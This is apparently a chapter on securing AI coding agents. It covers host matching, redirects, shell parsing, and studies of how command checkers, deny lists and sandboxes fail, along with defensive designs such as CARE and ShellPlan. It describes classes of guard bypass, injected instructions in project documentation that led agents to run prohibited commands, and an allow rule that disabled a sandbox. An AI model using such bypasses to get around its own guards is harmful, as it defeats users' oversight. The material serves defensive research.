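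A prefix test is particularly bad for hosts because the end of a name determines who controls it. The owner of `example.net` controls every name that ends in `.example.net`, including `library.example.net`, which passes a prefix test for `library.example` but is unrelated to it. A suffix test also fails if it ignores the dots, since `mylibrary.example` ends in `library.example`. The guard should split the host at its dots and compare whole labels.

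Anthropic now matches its page-fetching rules against the host of the requested address. The comparison ignores case and a final dot, since neither changes the host. A rule for `example.com` covers only that host, while a rule for `*.example.com` covers all its subdomains but not the host itself. A wildcard at the end of a rule cannot match across a dot, so `example.*` does not match longer domains that someone else could register.

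Parsing also prevents confusion over the user name, a rarely used part of the address that can come before the host. Berners-Lee warns that the user name can be long and resemble a trusted host, so a person reading from the left identifies the wrong server. An approval prompt can avoid this by showing the host separately.

Some addresses contain a number instead of a host name. It is usually written as four numbers separated by dots, but many systems accept several other forms. A guard that blocks certain numeric addresses, such as those of a company's internal computers, should convert each address to a single number before comparing them. Berners-Lee recommends this specifically for programs that filter access.

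Text patterns are unreliable for checking an address inside a shell command, because an extra option or a variable can prevent a match. Anthropic suggests blocking the shell's download programs and letting the agent fetch pages through the dedicated tool. If the restriction must hold, it suggests also adding the sandbox's list of permitted hosts.

### Redirects and name lookups

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to go to another address. Many programs follow redirects automatically. If Ana allows the agent to fetch pages from `library.example` and that site redirects to `archive.example`, the tool contacts a host that the guard did not approve. This can happen even if the permitted site is not malicious, because many websites forward visitors to whatever address a link specifies.

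The remedy is to switch off automatic redirects in the tool and treat each new address as a new request. The guard normalizes the address, compares its host with the rules, and stops after a fixed number of redirects in case they form a loop. Redirects can also cause needless refusals, because a short link may lead to a permitted site but the link's host doesn't show this. The guard could let the agent request the site's full address instead.

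A host name can also start pointing to a different computer after a guard has checked it. Before connecting, a program looks up the host's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the domain's owner can change that address at any time. Suppose a guard looks up a host, confirms that its address is not on the company's internal network, and approves the request. If the tool then looks up the host again, it may get a different address and connect to an internal computer.

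As with files, the guard should give the tool the same object it checked. It looks up the host name once, checks the numeric address, and has the tool connect to that address. The tool still uses the original host name to verify the server's security certificate. An allow list can't rely on numeric addresses alone, because hosting companies put many unrelated websites at one address. Alternatively, the developer can send all the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that looks up and checks each address, then connects on the agent's behalf.

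The content at an address can also change. RFC 3986 does not guarantee that an address will return the same information later, so a page the guard has approved may be different on the next visit. An agent that acts on the page's text should use the copy the guard examined.

A request to an approved host can still carry data that should not be sent. Singh and Srinivasa tested a setup in which a sandbox blocked the network and a program outside it delivered requests to approved services. The sandbox alone prevented all harm in 14 attack runs, but it blocked the two legitimate uploads among eight ordinary runs. Adding the delivery program restored both uploads, but in two of the 14 attack runs it also sent a secret to the approved service. The guard checked the destination correctly, but its rule did not cover the request's contents.

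## How shells read commands differently from guards

A single shell command can name several files and web addresses, start several programs and connect them. The shell rewrites the command's text in stages before running it. An agent's guard has to decide whether to allow the command before those stages run, so it must predict what the shell will do, usually with its own parser.

### From a string to a running program

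GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, lists the stages, and The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the standard for Unix shells, gives nearly the same sequence. Suppose Ana wants to know how long her notes are, and the model proposes this command:

`wc -l "to do.txt" notes/*.txt > count.txt`

1. *Splitting.* The shell cuts the text into `wc`, `-l`, `"to do.txt"`, `notes/*.txt`, `>` and `count.txt`. The quotation marks stop the space in the first file name from ending the word.
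2. *Parsing.* It groups these pieces into commands. Here there is one command, with one redirection.
3. *Expansion.* It replaces the wildcard with the names of the matching files, `notes/june.txt` and `notes/may.txt`. It then removes the quotation marks.
4. *Redirection.* It opens `count.txt` to receive the program's output, and drops `>` and the file name from the list of words.
5. *Execution.* It finds the program `wc` and starts it with the remaining words.

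| Reader | What it works with |
|---|---|
| The guard | One string of 41 characters |
| The operating system | Five words: `wc`, `-l`, `to do.txt`, `notes/june.txt`, `notes/may.txt` |
| The program `wc` | An instruction to count lines, and three files to count |

The shell passes `-l` to the program without interpreting it. The option makes `wc` count only lines, but it makes `ls`, which lists files, show details. The shell creates or overwrites `count.txt` itself and never passes that name to the program. A guard that examined only the program and its arguments would therefore conclude that this command changes no files.

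### What the text leaves open

The number of words a shell produces from a piece of text can depend on the text's quotation marks and on a variable's current value. For example, if the variable `title` contains `war diary`, the shell treats three similar spellings differently.

| Written in the command | Words the program receives |
|---|---|
| `$title` | Two: `war` and `diary` |
| `"$title"` | One: `war diary` |
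| `'$title'` | One: `$title`, with the dollar sign |

The first result also depends on a second variable, which sets where the shell splits text. GNU's *Shell Expansions* gives a fixed order for these replacements, and the shell always removes quotation marks last. A guard that removes them first can't distinguish between the rows.

The program that a command runs can depend on a variable. According to GNU's *Simple Command Expansion*, the shell takes the first word that remains after expansion as the name of the command. `$EDITOR notes.txt` therefore opens the notes in whatever editor the user has chosen, and the command's text doesn't show which one. Expansion can also start programs. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` and inserts its output before running `echo`, so a guard that finds only `echo` misses `date`.

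The Open Group's standard requires a shell reading a script to run each complete command before it splits the next one into words. An earlier line can therefore change how the shell reads a later one, for instance by defining an alias, but the guard has to check both lines before either has run.

Copying the grammar is hard even without these dependencies. In *The Bourne-Again Shell*, Bash's maintainer, Ramey, repeats another programmer's complaint that nobody really knows the grammar of the original Unix shell, and calls the later standard grammar imperfect but the best available. A word's meaning depends heavily on its position. Ramey's example is `for for in for; do for=for; done; echo $for`, a valid command that prints "for" and uses the word as a keyword, a variable name and text. The standard also leaves some behaviour unspecified, so two shells can both follow it and still handle the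 same command differently, and a guard that matches one of them exactly may be wrong about the other.

### How guards approximate the shell

Some guards compare the beginning of the text with a list. Others split the text into words first, and several newer ones build a syntax tree, which shows which words belong to which command. Many use a parsing library called tree-sitter. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the open-source agent OpenCode parses every command with tree-sitter and works out the file paths in the arguments of commands that handle files. If a path leads outside the project, OpenCode asks the user.

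When the user chooses "always allow", OpenCode decides how much of the command the permission covers by using a dictionary of about 130 entries, written by a language model. Each entry gives the number of leading words that identify a command. For `git`, the number is two, so approving one `git commit` permits later `git commit` commands with any arguments, but not other `git` subcommands.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, argues that a guard cannot use a single parser both to approve safe commands and to refuse dangerous ones. To approve a command safely, the guard has to read it exactly as the shell will, but to refuse dangerous commands, it has to catch anything that *might* be dangerous, including text it can only partly parse. Joshi therefore suggests a strict reading for approvals and a permissive one for refusals. The strict reading accepts a small grammar and asks the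 user about everything outside it. This leads to more prompts for odd but harmless commands, and Joshi's own agent program does not yet meet the rule.

### Testing checkers against Bash

Li's *ParseGap* measures how often these approximations fail. Li tested the November 2026 versions of eight coding agents. Claude Code was not among them, and Li excluded closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

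Li ran each test command through the vendor's own unmodified checker, the part of the agent that decides whether to allow shell commands, and also in Bash 5.2, inside an isolated container without a network connection. Monitoring software in the container recorded which programs started and which files changed. A reference policy allowed common programs for inspecting files and prohibited all other programs and any lasting changes to files. Li counted a violation only if the checker allowed the command *and* Bash did something the policy prohibits. A malformed command that had no effect therefore counted neither for nor against a checker. This left 4,174 test commands with a prohibited effect.

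Li sorts the violations by the boundary where the guard's interpretation differs from the actual outcome. A violation can involve more than one boundary.

| Boundary | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Parse | The checker and Bash disagree about where commands begin and end, or about their words, and the disagreement leads to the approval |
| Utility | They agree on the commands, but a program's arguments, settings placed before its name, or a redirection cause a prohibited effect |
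| Confinement | The command runs under weaker limits than the user configured, and has an effect that the configured sandbox would have prevented |

The program `date` normally displays the time, but with certain arguments it sets the computer's clock. A guard that treats `date` as display-only can parse such a command correctly and still misjudge what it does.

Li found 17 root causes. Seven are parsing differences, five concern utilities, settings or redirections, two concern confinement or the built-in judgment of danger, and one is a fault in the order of rules. The other two are permissive defaults in modes that run without a user present. Li does not count these defaults as enforcement defects because the agent is meant to run such commands in those modes.

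Li reported the new defects to the vendors and maintainers on November 22, 2026, and is withholding the exact triggers during a 90-day disclosure period, which ends on February 20, 2027.

### Good parsing and bad utilities

The first two columns of figures below show how many prohibited commands each checker allowed. The syntax cases combine features of the shell's grammar, and the utility cases come from the manuals of ordinary programs. The last two columns come from a separate set of everyday commands. They show how often each checker interrupted the user over a read-only command, and how many commands it allowed that do more than read.

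| Agent | Syntax cases allowed (of 405) | Utility cases allowed (of 55) | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 2.5% | 12 |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 1.9% | 53 |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | 0% | 219 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 3.7% | 39 |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 2.5% | 48 |
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 11.2% | 18 |
| Codex | 3.0% | 39 | 23.0% | 2 |
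| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 17.4% | 2 |

Cline's last two figures are not comparable with the rest because they come from its standard check, which Li could not match to the reference policy.

Five of the eight checkers allowed 4% or less of the syntax cases, which suggests that careful parsing works fairly well against them. Parsing helped much less with the utility cases. Codex allowed 3% of the syntax cases but 39 of the 55 utility cases, because it recognized the right program but had no rule about what the program's arguments could do. Mistral Vibe has handwritten checks for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the utility cases. An early version of ShellPlan, Li's replacement for such checkers, had no rules about utilities and allowed 32.

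Parsing failures can also spread through shared code. One defect in tree-sitter's Bash grammar could hide a second command from both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. The syntax tree did not contain that command, so their deny rules never checked it. In another product, the parser worked correctly and the checker correctly returned "ask", but an allow rule then changed that verdict to an approval. Always keeping the stricter of two verdicts, as described earlier for length limits, would prevent that fault.

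Li built or collected these commands to cause trouble, so the percentages depend on the mix of commands. Li also replayed 60 recorded sessions in which agents had worked on real software projects. Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each approved 340 to 355 commands from those sessions, and only four per product broke the policy, leaving aside routine updates to version-control records. All four edited files in place, and one extra deny rule would have caught them. Roo Code's checker was wrong about more than half of the difficult syntax but only about 1% of the ordinary work it approved. A developer who watches only ordinary sessions would have little reason to suspect the higher error rate.

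Continue made no errors in the 185 commands it approved in those sessions, but it escalated 384 of the 564 steps that only read files. Users readily approve prompts, so a checker that prompts them this often may protect them less than one would expect from its error rate.

Li did not count reading files outside the project as a violation, so a checker could score well on the tests and still let an agent read private data.

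### An approval that removed the sandbox

Codex was the clearest example at the sandbox boundary. On its own, its read-only sandbox prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 utility cases, regardless of the checker's verdict. But when every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran the command outside the sandbox, even if the user had started Codex in read-only mode. The 39 utility cases that its rules allowed therefore lost the sandbox's protection. Li derived the figure of 39 from the checker's verdicts and confirmed the behaviour in ten live runs.

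The sandbox limits the effects $E(T(s),\sigma)$ in the soundness condition, and in Codex the approval removed that limit. A user who writes a rule to avoid prompts for harmless inspection commands would hardly expect this. A sandbox can catch what a guard misses only if the guard's decision cannot switch the sandbox off, so the case also weakens a common argument for tolerating imperfect guards.

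### Trials with live models

A flaw in a checker matters only if an agent can reach it, so Li ran all eight products unmodified, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every model received 46 test commands, 33 under rules meant to restrict the agent and 13 in permissive modes. Another 56 control runs to check that the guards were working all ended as expected.

Under restrictive rules, the prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the OpenAI model and 24 of 33 with the DeepSeek model. Each of the 16 combinations of agent and model produced the effect at least once, 14 of them despite restrictive rules. The other two combinations both used Continue, and the effect resulted from its permissive default. Across both parts of the experiment, the DeepSeek model failed to produce the effect in 12 trials. In nine of those it made no tool call, so the model's caution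 prevented the effect more often than the guards did.

These rates are weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed, because Li asked the models directly to run the test commands and chose commands that could expose known weaknesses. The trials do show that the flaws exist in complete products, not only in isolated checkers. A smaller experiment came closer to a real attack by placing the instructions in a project's documentation. All nine attempts against OpenCode and Roo Code succeeded with the OpenAI model, and three of nine succeeded with the DeepSeek model. Nine attempts per model are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an attacker doesn't need the user's cooperation.

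### Public advisories

Li counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Ten mainstream agents account for 58 of them, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, accounts for the other 113. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) attribute 77 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories filed by mid-April to its command-policy component, and trace them to the assumption that a command can be identified from its text. The totals are a poor way to rank products, because a popular open-source project attracts many researchers and may publish every finding separately. But they do show that the problem kept recurring after vendors knew about it.

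GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (August 2025) and *CVE-2025-58764* (September 2025) each describe a command parsing error in Claude Code that let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. To exploit either error, an attacker first had to get text into the model's context. Version 1.0.20 fixed the first error and version 1.0.105 fixed the second. Users with automatic updates received both fixes.

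Five more advisories about coding agents and their software kits appeared between October 13 and 16, 2026. The details vary, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, sees one pattern in all five: the agent checks something other than what finally runs.

| Product | Class of flaw | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | Checker and shell read a command differently | Fixed in 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | Checker and shell read a command differently | No fix; development ended in May 2026 |
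| Junie CLI | Runs code through a project's tool-server settings | Fixed in 26.8.3 |
| ZCode | Connects to a project's tool servers without asking | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Passes on a session identifier that a program can read as an option | Fixed in 0.2.121 |

Only the first two are about reading shell commands. ZCode ran no check that a parser could have got wrong. The flaw in Anthropic's software kit resembles a failure at the utility boundary, because a program interpreted an argument in a way the caller had not intended. It affected only applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders.

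The Mistral Vibe entry also shows the limits of fixing one parsing difference at a time. The fix was released in September, and in November Li found another difference in version 3.1.4. Similarly, SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reported in July that Continue was the only agent to block every case in a security company's survey. But Continue later allowed nine of Li's utility cases.

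### Listing commands to forbid an effect

Even a guard that parsed every command perfectly could allow what a deny list was meant to prevent. Suppose a rule forbids `echo` because the user wants the agent to print nothing. `printf` also prints text, but the guard would find no rule against it and let it run.

Parsing determines which command a string contains, whereas a deny list has to cover every command with the unwanted effect. Let $C_e$ be the set of commands on a machine that can produce the effect $e$. A deny list $L$ prevents $e$ only if

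$$C_e\subseteq L.$$

A better parser makes it more certain whether a given command belongs to $L$. It adds nothing to $L$.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often real deny lists fall short. They collected 1,709 lists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner.

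A language model first proposed which of these operations each command on a standard Linux system could perform, and with which arguments. The researchers then ran each proposal in a sandbox on a marked file and kept it only if the effect occurred. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, they assumed the list was meant to prevent that operation. They called the list fragile for that operation if no rule blocked another installed command that could perform it.

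By this measure, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that target a given operation were fragile, depending on the operation. The experiment assumes flawless matching, so the parsing errors that Li measured would cause further failures. The model may also have missed some commands, which would make the true figures higher.

Extending the lists is impractical. On average, a list would need 217 more commands to block reading completely, 54 more to block deleting, and 3 more to block changing permissions. Many of the missing commands also have legitimate uses, and a list that blocked them all would leave a coding agent with few tools. Chen and Lin found signs that list authors leave such commands out on purpose. Commands that can perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for those that can perform only one. Less popular commands were also more likely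 to be missing, probably because the list authors had not thought of them.

"Fragile" may be too harsh for some of these lists. A user who denies one deletion command may only want to stop the agent from using it out of habit, and the rule does that. Chen and Lin inferred users' intentions from the rules and did not ask them. Nearly all the lists come from little-known projects, 1,629 of them with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The result is most serious for users who believe that denying a few familiar commands protects a file.

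An allow list doesn't need to be complete, but allowing a program also allows everything its arguments can make it do, and the utility boundary applies there.

### What vendors intend command rules to do

These results are consistent with Anthropic's warning that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program. Such a rule stops a cooperative model from doing something the user doesn't want, without asking the user each time. If the model writes the command in an unusual form that the rule misses, the user's other rules and the current mode decide what happens. The user may still get a prompt, but may not in a mode that skips prompts. The parsing errors of 2025, by contrast, skipped a confirmation that the user should have received, and they became security advisories with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

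Anthropic's documentation describes a partial version of Joshi's two readings, in which allow rules match more narrowly than deny rules. A command can begin by setting a variable for the program that follows. An allow rule matches such a command only if the variable is on a list of harmless ones, while a deny rule matches it regardless of the variable.

Even when an allow rule covers `wc`, Claude Code checks the file in `> count.txt` against its rules for editing, as if the agent had asked to write it directly. It also asks the user before running some inspection programs with an unquoted wildcard, because the program could read a matching file name as an option that deletes or writes. A general rule for `find`, which searches for files, does not approve the forms that delete files or start other programs.

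Claude Code's permission rules have documented gaps. Some programs prepare a working environment and then run whatever command follows their name. An allow rule for everything after such a name permits any program, so Anthropic recommends naming the inner command in the rule as well. Rules that forbid reading a file apply to Claude Code's own tools and to the shell commands it recognizes as reading files, but not to a script that opens the file itself, because the file's name need not appear in the command.

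The sandbox does restrict such a script, because it also covers the programs that a command starts. With the sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking, even if the user has a general rule to ask about every shell command. More specific rules to ask still apply. A misread command could therefore run without a prompt, but it would still run within the operating system's limits. In the Codex versions that Li tested, a matching allow rule replaced those limits, so a misread command ran with neither the limits nor a prompt.

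## Giving the guard and the tool one interpretation

Every coding agent that Li tested checks its own interpretation of a command and then sends the original text to a shell, which interprets it again. Developers can normalize the text to bring the guard's interpretation closer to the shell's. They can also have the tool execute the guard's interpretation, which avoids a second one, or have the operating system limit the command's effects regardless of how it is interpreted.

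### Normalizing the text, then judging it

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a guard of the same name that examines one shell command at a time.

1. *Canonicalization.* CARE removes wrappers that merely start another shell, simplifies quotation marks and escapes, and undoes a limited amount of encoding. It applies these rewrites once, in a fixed order, without running anything. It also keeps the original words, so later steps can match either version.
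2. *Parsing.* A parser turns the rewritten command into a syntax tree. If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE blocks the command.
3. *Scoring.* CARE gives the command four scores from 0 to 1. They measure the risk of the program ($s_{\text{prog}}$), of the files it would read or change ($s_{\text{path}}$), of any match with 139 known dangerous patterns ($s_{\text{pat}}$), and of structures such as nested commands ($s_{\text{struct}}$).
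4. *Decision.* CARE adds up the weighted scores. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15, blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as doubtful.

$$\text{score}=0.3\,s_{\text{prog}}+0.3\,s_{\text{path}}+0.3\,s_{\text{pat}}+0.1\,s_{\text{struct}}$$

One of the paper's examples is a harmless command that copies a finished program to another computer. The command gets a program score of 0.40 for transferring files and 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between computers. The other two scores are zero. The total is 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic block.

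CARE blocks a doubtful command without consulting a language model if the command strongly matches a rule from a public catalogue of attacks, uses a high-risk kind of program, writes to a protected path or touches a file that holds secrets. Otherwise it sends the model the command, its score and the reasons for the score, and the model answers "safe" or "dangerous". If CARE cannot interpret the answer, it blocks the command. The model approved the file transfer.

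### What CARE catches and misses

The main test had 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, none of which Liu and colleagues had used to set the weights and thresholds. CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked 0.91% of the safe ones, for an F1 score of 85.64%. Of the 549 commands, 117 were doubtful, and CARE consulted the language model about 23. The model released three, all harmless file transfers, and blocked the other 20.

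CARE's performance came mostly from its fixed rules. Without the language model, it caught the same dangerous commands and blocked six safe ones instead of three, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same model judged every command on its own, it caught only 67.27% of the dangerous ones and blocked 11.25% of the safe ones.

Lowering the limit for automatic approval from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection of dangerous commands to 96.82%, but CARE without its language model then blocked 23.10% of the safe commands. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE at its normal setting would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 90 harmless ones.

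On 250 dangerous commands in disguised spellings, CARE without the language model caught 91.6%, while a simple list of 22 patterns caught 39.2%. CARE did best on commands inside extra shell wrappers (98%) and worst on escapes and encodings (84%). Canonicalization's contribution is unknown because Liu and colleagues report no version of CARE without that step. When they removed the other components one at a time, the F1 score fell by 26.68 points without the program score and by only 1.79 points without the structural analysis. Knowing what programs do evidently mattered more on this test than parsing commands precisely, which is consistent with the many utility failures in Li's tests of vendors' checkers.

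In another experiment, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests. For each guard, the researchers ran the approved commands in a container. With no guard, 74.83% of the 600 ran successfully. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37.33%, but turning on its language model raised it to 52.50%, because the model released commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the commands, which may have made it more likely to approve them. For an agent that reads hostile material, CARE is safer without the language model, although it then blocks more harmless commands.

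Liu and colleagues state that CARE judges single commands. An attack that downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it in three separate steps is outside its scope, although CARE still checks each step. They also say that CARE doesn't replace a sandbox or protection against changes made between the check and the action.

CARE also sends the shell the original command, not the canonical text, so its approval protects only if CARE's rewriting and the shell's expansion lead to the same action. Sending the canonical text instead would not fully solve this, since the shell would parse it again. The rewriting is deliberately incomplete and need not preserve the meaning of every command. This lets CARE give a verdict on almost any command, including many that a stricter design would reject. In a test on 300 everyday tasks, it blocked one.

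### Parsing once and executing the result

ShellPlan, which Li built after testing the vendors' checkers, interprets a command once and executes the result itself. Like the parsers of language-theoretic security, it analyses the whole input before acting on any of it. Suppose the model proposes a version of Ana's earlier command that counts the lines in her notes without saving the answer:

`wc -l "to do.txt" notes/*.txt`

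1. *Compile.* ShellPlan accepts part of Bash's grammar, mainly simple commands joined by operators such as `&&`. Arguments may contain variables and wildcards, but the name of each program has to appear literally, so `$EDITOR notes.txt` goes to the user. The result is a typed plan, a data structure with separate fields for variable settings, program, arguments and redirections. Here the plan contains the program `wc`, an option, a file name and a wildcard.
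2. *Authorize.* ShellPlan checks the program against the user's policy and the arguments against a positive specification, a list of the options and the number of file names that the program may receive. It escalates anything that is not on the list, even if it happens to be harmless.
3. *Expand and check again.* It replaces the wildcard with the matching file names and repeats the check on the final arguments, because a file's name can look like an option.
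4. *Execute.* It asks the operating system to start `wc` with exactly those five words. No shell takes part.

If the command ended in `> count.txt`, it would be escalated under a read-only policy, which lets commands discard output but not save it. Under a policy that permits writing in the project, ShellPlan opens the file itself and checks every folder along its path, much as in the procedure for safe path resolution.

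ShellPlan has specifications for 20 common programs. Git needs an extra check because a project's settings can make Git start other programs. Before each Git command, ShellPlan inspects those settings and continues only if all of them are on an approved list.

### The single-interpretation theorem

In the notation of the soundness condition, ShellPlan makes $T(s)$ equal to $G(s)$, so the condition becomes

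$$E(G(s),\sigma)\subseteq A(G(s)).$$

A parsing mismatch between the guard and the shell can no longer make the guard allow a command it should block. ShellPlan can still misread Bash's grammar and produce a different result than Bash would, but the command that runs is still the one ShellPlan approved. In one test, a harmless command that should have printed `test=hello world` printed only `test=` under ShellPlan.

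Under Li's theorem, if ShellPlan does not approve a command, it runs at most a few fixed, read-only checks. It starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its output files. If it approves the command, every process it starts directly is either one of those checks or a step of the approved plan that has also passed the checks after expansion. No part of the original text reaches a shell. The proof uses induction on how deeply commands are nested, since each inner command has a strictly smaller plan and goes through the same checks.

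This theorem limits what ShellPlan starts, but says nothing about what a program does once it is running. A second theorem bounds the effects of plans in which every program has a specification. Such a plan can start only its own programs, the fixed checks and helpers that trusted settings call for. It can write only to approved output files, apart from temporary files for sorting and routine updates to Git's index. The bound depends on two assumptions:

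- *The surroundings are trustworthy.* The attacker may control the text that the agent reads and the files in the project, but not the programs, settings and inherited variables outside it.
- *Specified programs behave as their specifications describe.* Given permitted arguments, they write no other files and start no unexpected programs.

Li tested the second assumption on the installed versions of the programs. Across 1,213 options, ShellPlan always matched the programs on whether an option takes the next word as its value. In 765 runs with approved Git settings, Git started no unexpected program. These tests support the assumption for those versions but cannot prove it.

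The second theorem excludes programs that run a project's own code, such as test runners. Li measured the consequence with a policy that also permitted pytest, a common Python test runner. Of 398 commands that ShellPlan approved in recorded sessions, 44 had effects that the reference policy prohibits, and all 44 were pytest runs. ShellPlan interpreted these commands correctly but couldn't determine what the project's tests would do.

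### ShellPlan's results and costs

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 test commands with a prohibited effect. Among the everyday commands, it escalated 12 of the 161 that only read files and allowed none of the other 316. Codex and Mistral Vibe, the vendors' checkers that came closest to allowing none of those 316, escalated more than twice as many of the read-only commands as ShellPlan did.

Li also gave ten models 19 tasks each. Nine tasks led to a prohibited action, and the other ten were harmless. No one was available to answer prompts, so every escalated command failed.

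| Guard | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

With zero successes in 90 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The six-second figure comes from a judge that ran as a remote service. Language-model judges are not always this slow. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge on local hardware took about 46 milliseconds per command.

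Part of the loss in harmless tasks comes from the test's design. Four of the ten tasks asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support, to find out whether the models would recover. The models completed 25 of those 40 runs. On the six ordinary tasks, they completed 49 of 60 runs with ShellPlan and 53 without a guard. A strict grammar causes little loss with a capable model, since the six strongest models usually rewrote a rejected command or used another tool, and completed 56 of their 60 harmless runs. The four smaller models completed only 18 of 40, compared with 33 without a guard.

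Coverage varied even more between agents. In 48 recorded sessions on real software projects, ShellPlan admitted 343 of the 456 steps that only read files, slightly more than Codex. In 12 sessions recorded with a different agent program, OpenHands, it admitted none of the 108 such steps. Every command in those sessions began with `cd`, which changes the current folder, and ShellPlan rejects `cd` because it does not track the folder from one command to the next. `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines and has no specification yet, caused 198 of the 221 escalations across both sets. Adding support for both would remove most of these escalations, but each addition gives the guard more behaviour to model correctly.

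Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests, which makes the zeros less persuasive than results from an independent team would be. Li did fix the protocol and predictions for the recorded sessions before running them, which gives some protection against this. Another reason for caution is that careful reviews of two earlier versions found 14 separate security flaws, and the final version still has a known gap that can let a command change some of Git's internal files when the policy permits writing in the project. ShellPlan is also not yet robust enough for everyday use. In a stress test, another program kept replacing a folder with a link while ShellPlan tried to write there. None of the 1,000 writes landed outside the project, but 741 attempts ended in errors that ShellPlan did not handle.

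A tool with structured arguments avoids the shell's grammar, but each of its fields still needs a single meaning. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a guard that judges typed actions, each consisting of an operation and the files it affects. Two components that produced these actions used one field for different purposes, so the guard gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on which component had sent it. The 313 test cases Jing had inherited from an earlier study did not reveal this fault, which was found by tests that sent the same request through both components.

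### Limits that do not depend on the text

When a sandboxed process tries to open a file, contact a server or gain more rights, the operating system checks the attempt against fixed limits. A sandbox can therefore restrict a test runner whose code neither CARE nor ShellPlan can judge.

A sandbox cannot distinguish a harmful action from a useful one if both stay inside its limits. If Ana lets an agent edit her diary, the sandbox has to permit writing in the diary folder, so it allows a write that erases an entry as well as one that corrects a spelling. In Li's tests of Codex, in the mode that permits writing in the project, the sandbox protected Git's internal files in all 8 cases and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as the user had configured it to do. Backups outside the writable folders help, since the agent cannot damage them.

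Jing compared a guard with operating-system limits. Without either, 25 of 65 test scripts had effects that the policy prohibits. When the typed-action guard examined the scripts first, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. Jing then wrote the same policy as a profile for AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts which files each program can use. Eight of the 25 effects still occurred, partly because a profile that lets a program write in a folder also lets it destroy what is there. The experiment is small, and a better profile might have stopped more, but no profile could protect a writable folder from every bad write.

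Reading raises a similar problem. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, sandboxing controls only whether an agent can access information, and a separate method, information flow control, has to govern how the agent uses it. This method labels data by origin and sensitivity and tracks the labels, so it can, for example, stop a user's location from reaching an outside server. It is difficult to apply to a language model because the model mixes all its inputs, and it is hard to determine which ones influenced a given output.

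Strict limits also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 command-line tasks, with and without restrictions modelled on those of large organizations. The strictest policy blocked all but a fixed list of internet domains, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The combination whose success rate fell least, Grok 4.5 in xAI's agent program, had the largest increase in cost.

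Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under this policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, mostly because agents ran out of time or produced wrong answers while working around a restriction. The losses were concentrated in 32 tasks whose official solution no longer worked, so a developer can predict much of the drop by running known solutions inside the sandbox before any agent uses it. The baseline gave agents full administrator rights and an open network, so a team that already restricts its agents would see a smaller drop. The experiment did not measure how many attacks the restrictions stop.

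### Turning a policy into system-call limits

A sandbox with one fixed set of limits has to permit everything any of the agent's tasks might need. Limits set for each tool call could be much narrower. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating these per-call limits from the policy just before a tool starts.

Each tool declares the files, network access and other resources it needs. AgentKernel keeps only the permissions on which all the relevant parties agree. If the developer permits the set $S_{\text{dev}}$, the operator permits $S_{\text{ops}}$ and the current context permits $S_{\text{ctx}}$, the tool gets

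$$S_{\text{eff}}=S_{\text{dev}}\cap S_{\text{ops}}\cap S_{\text{ctx}}.$$

For a diary tool, the developer might permit all of Ana's documents, the operator only `diary` and `letters`, and the current task only `diary`. The tool can then use only `diary`. If one setting is too broad, it still can't give the tool access to anything another setting leaves out.

A trusted background program converts the result into a list of permitted file paths and network addresses. It installs the list using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the operating system's core, and then starts the tool. The checks examine system calls, the requests through which every program opens files and connects to servers. They also apply to any program the tool starts. If a process requests a file or address that isn't on the list, AgentKernel pauses it.

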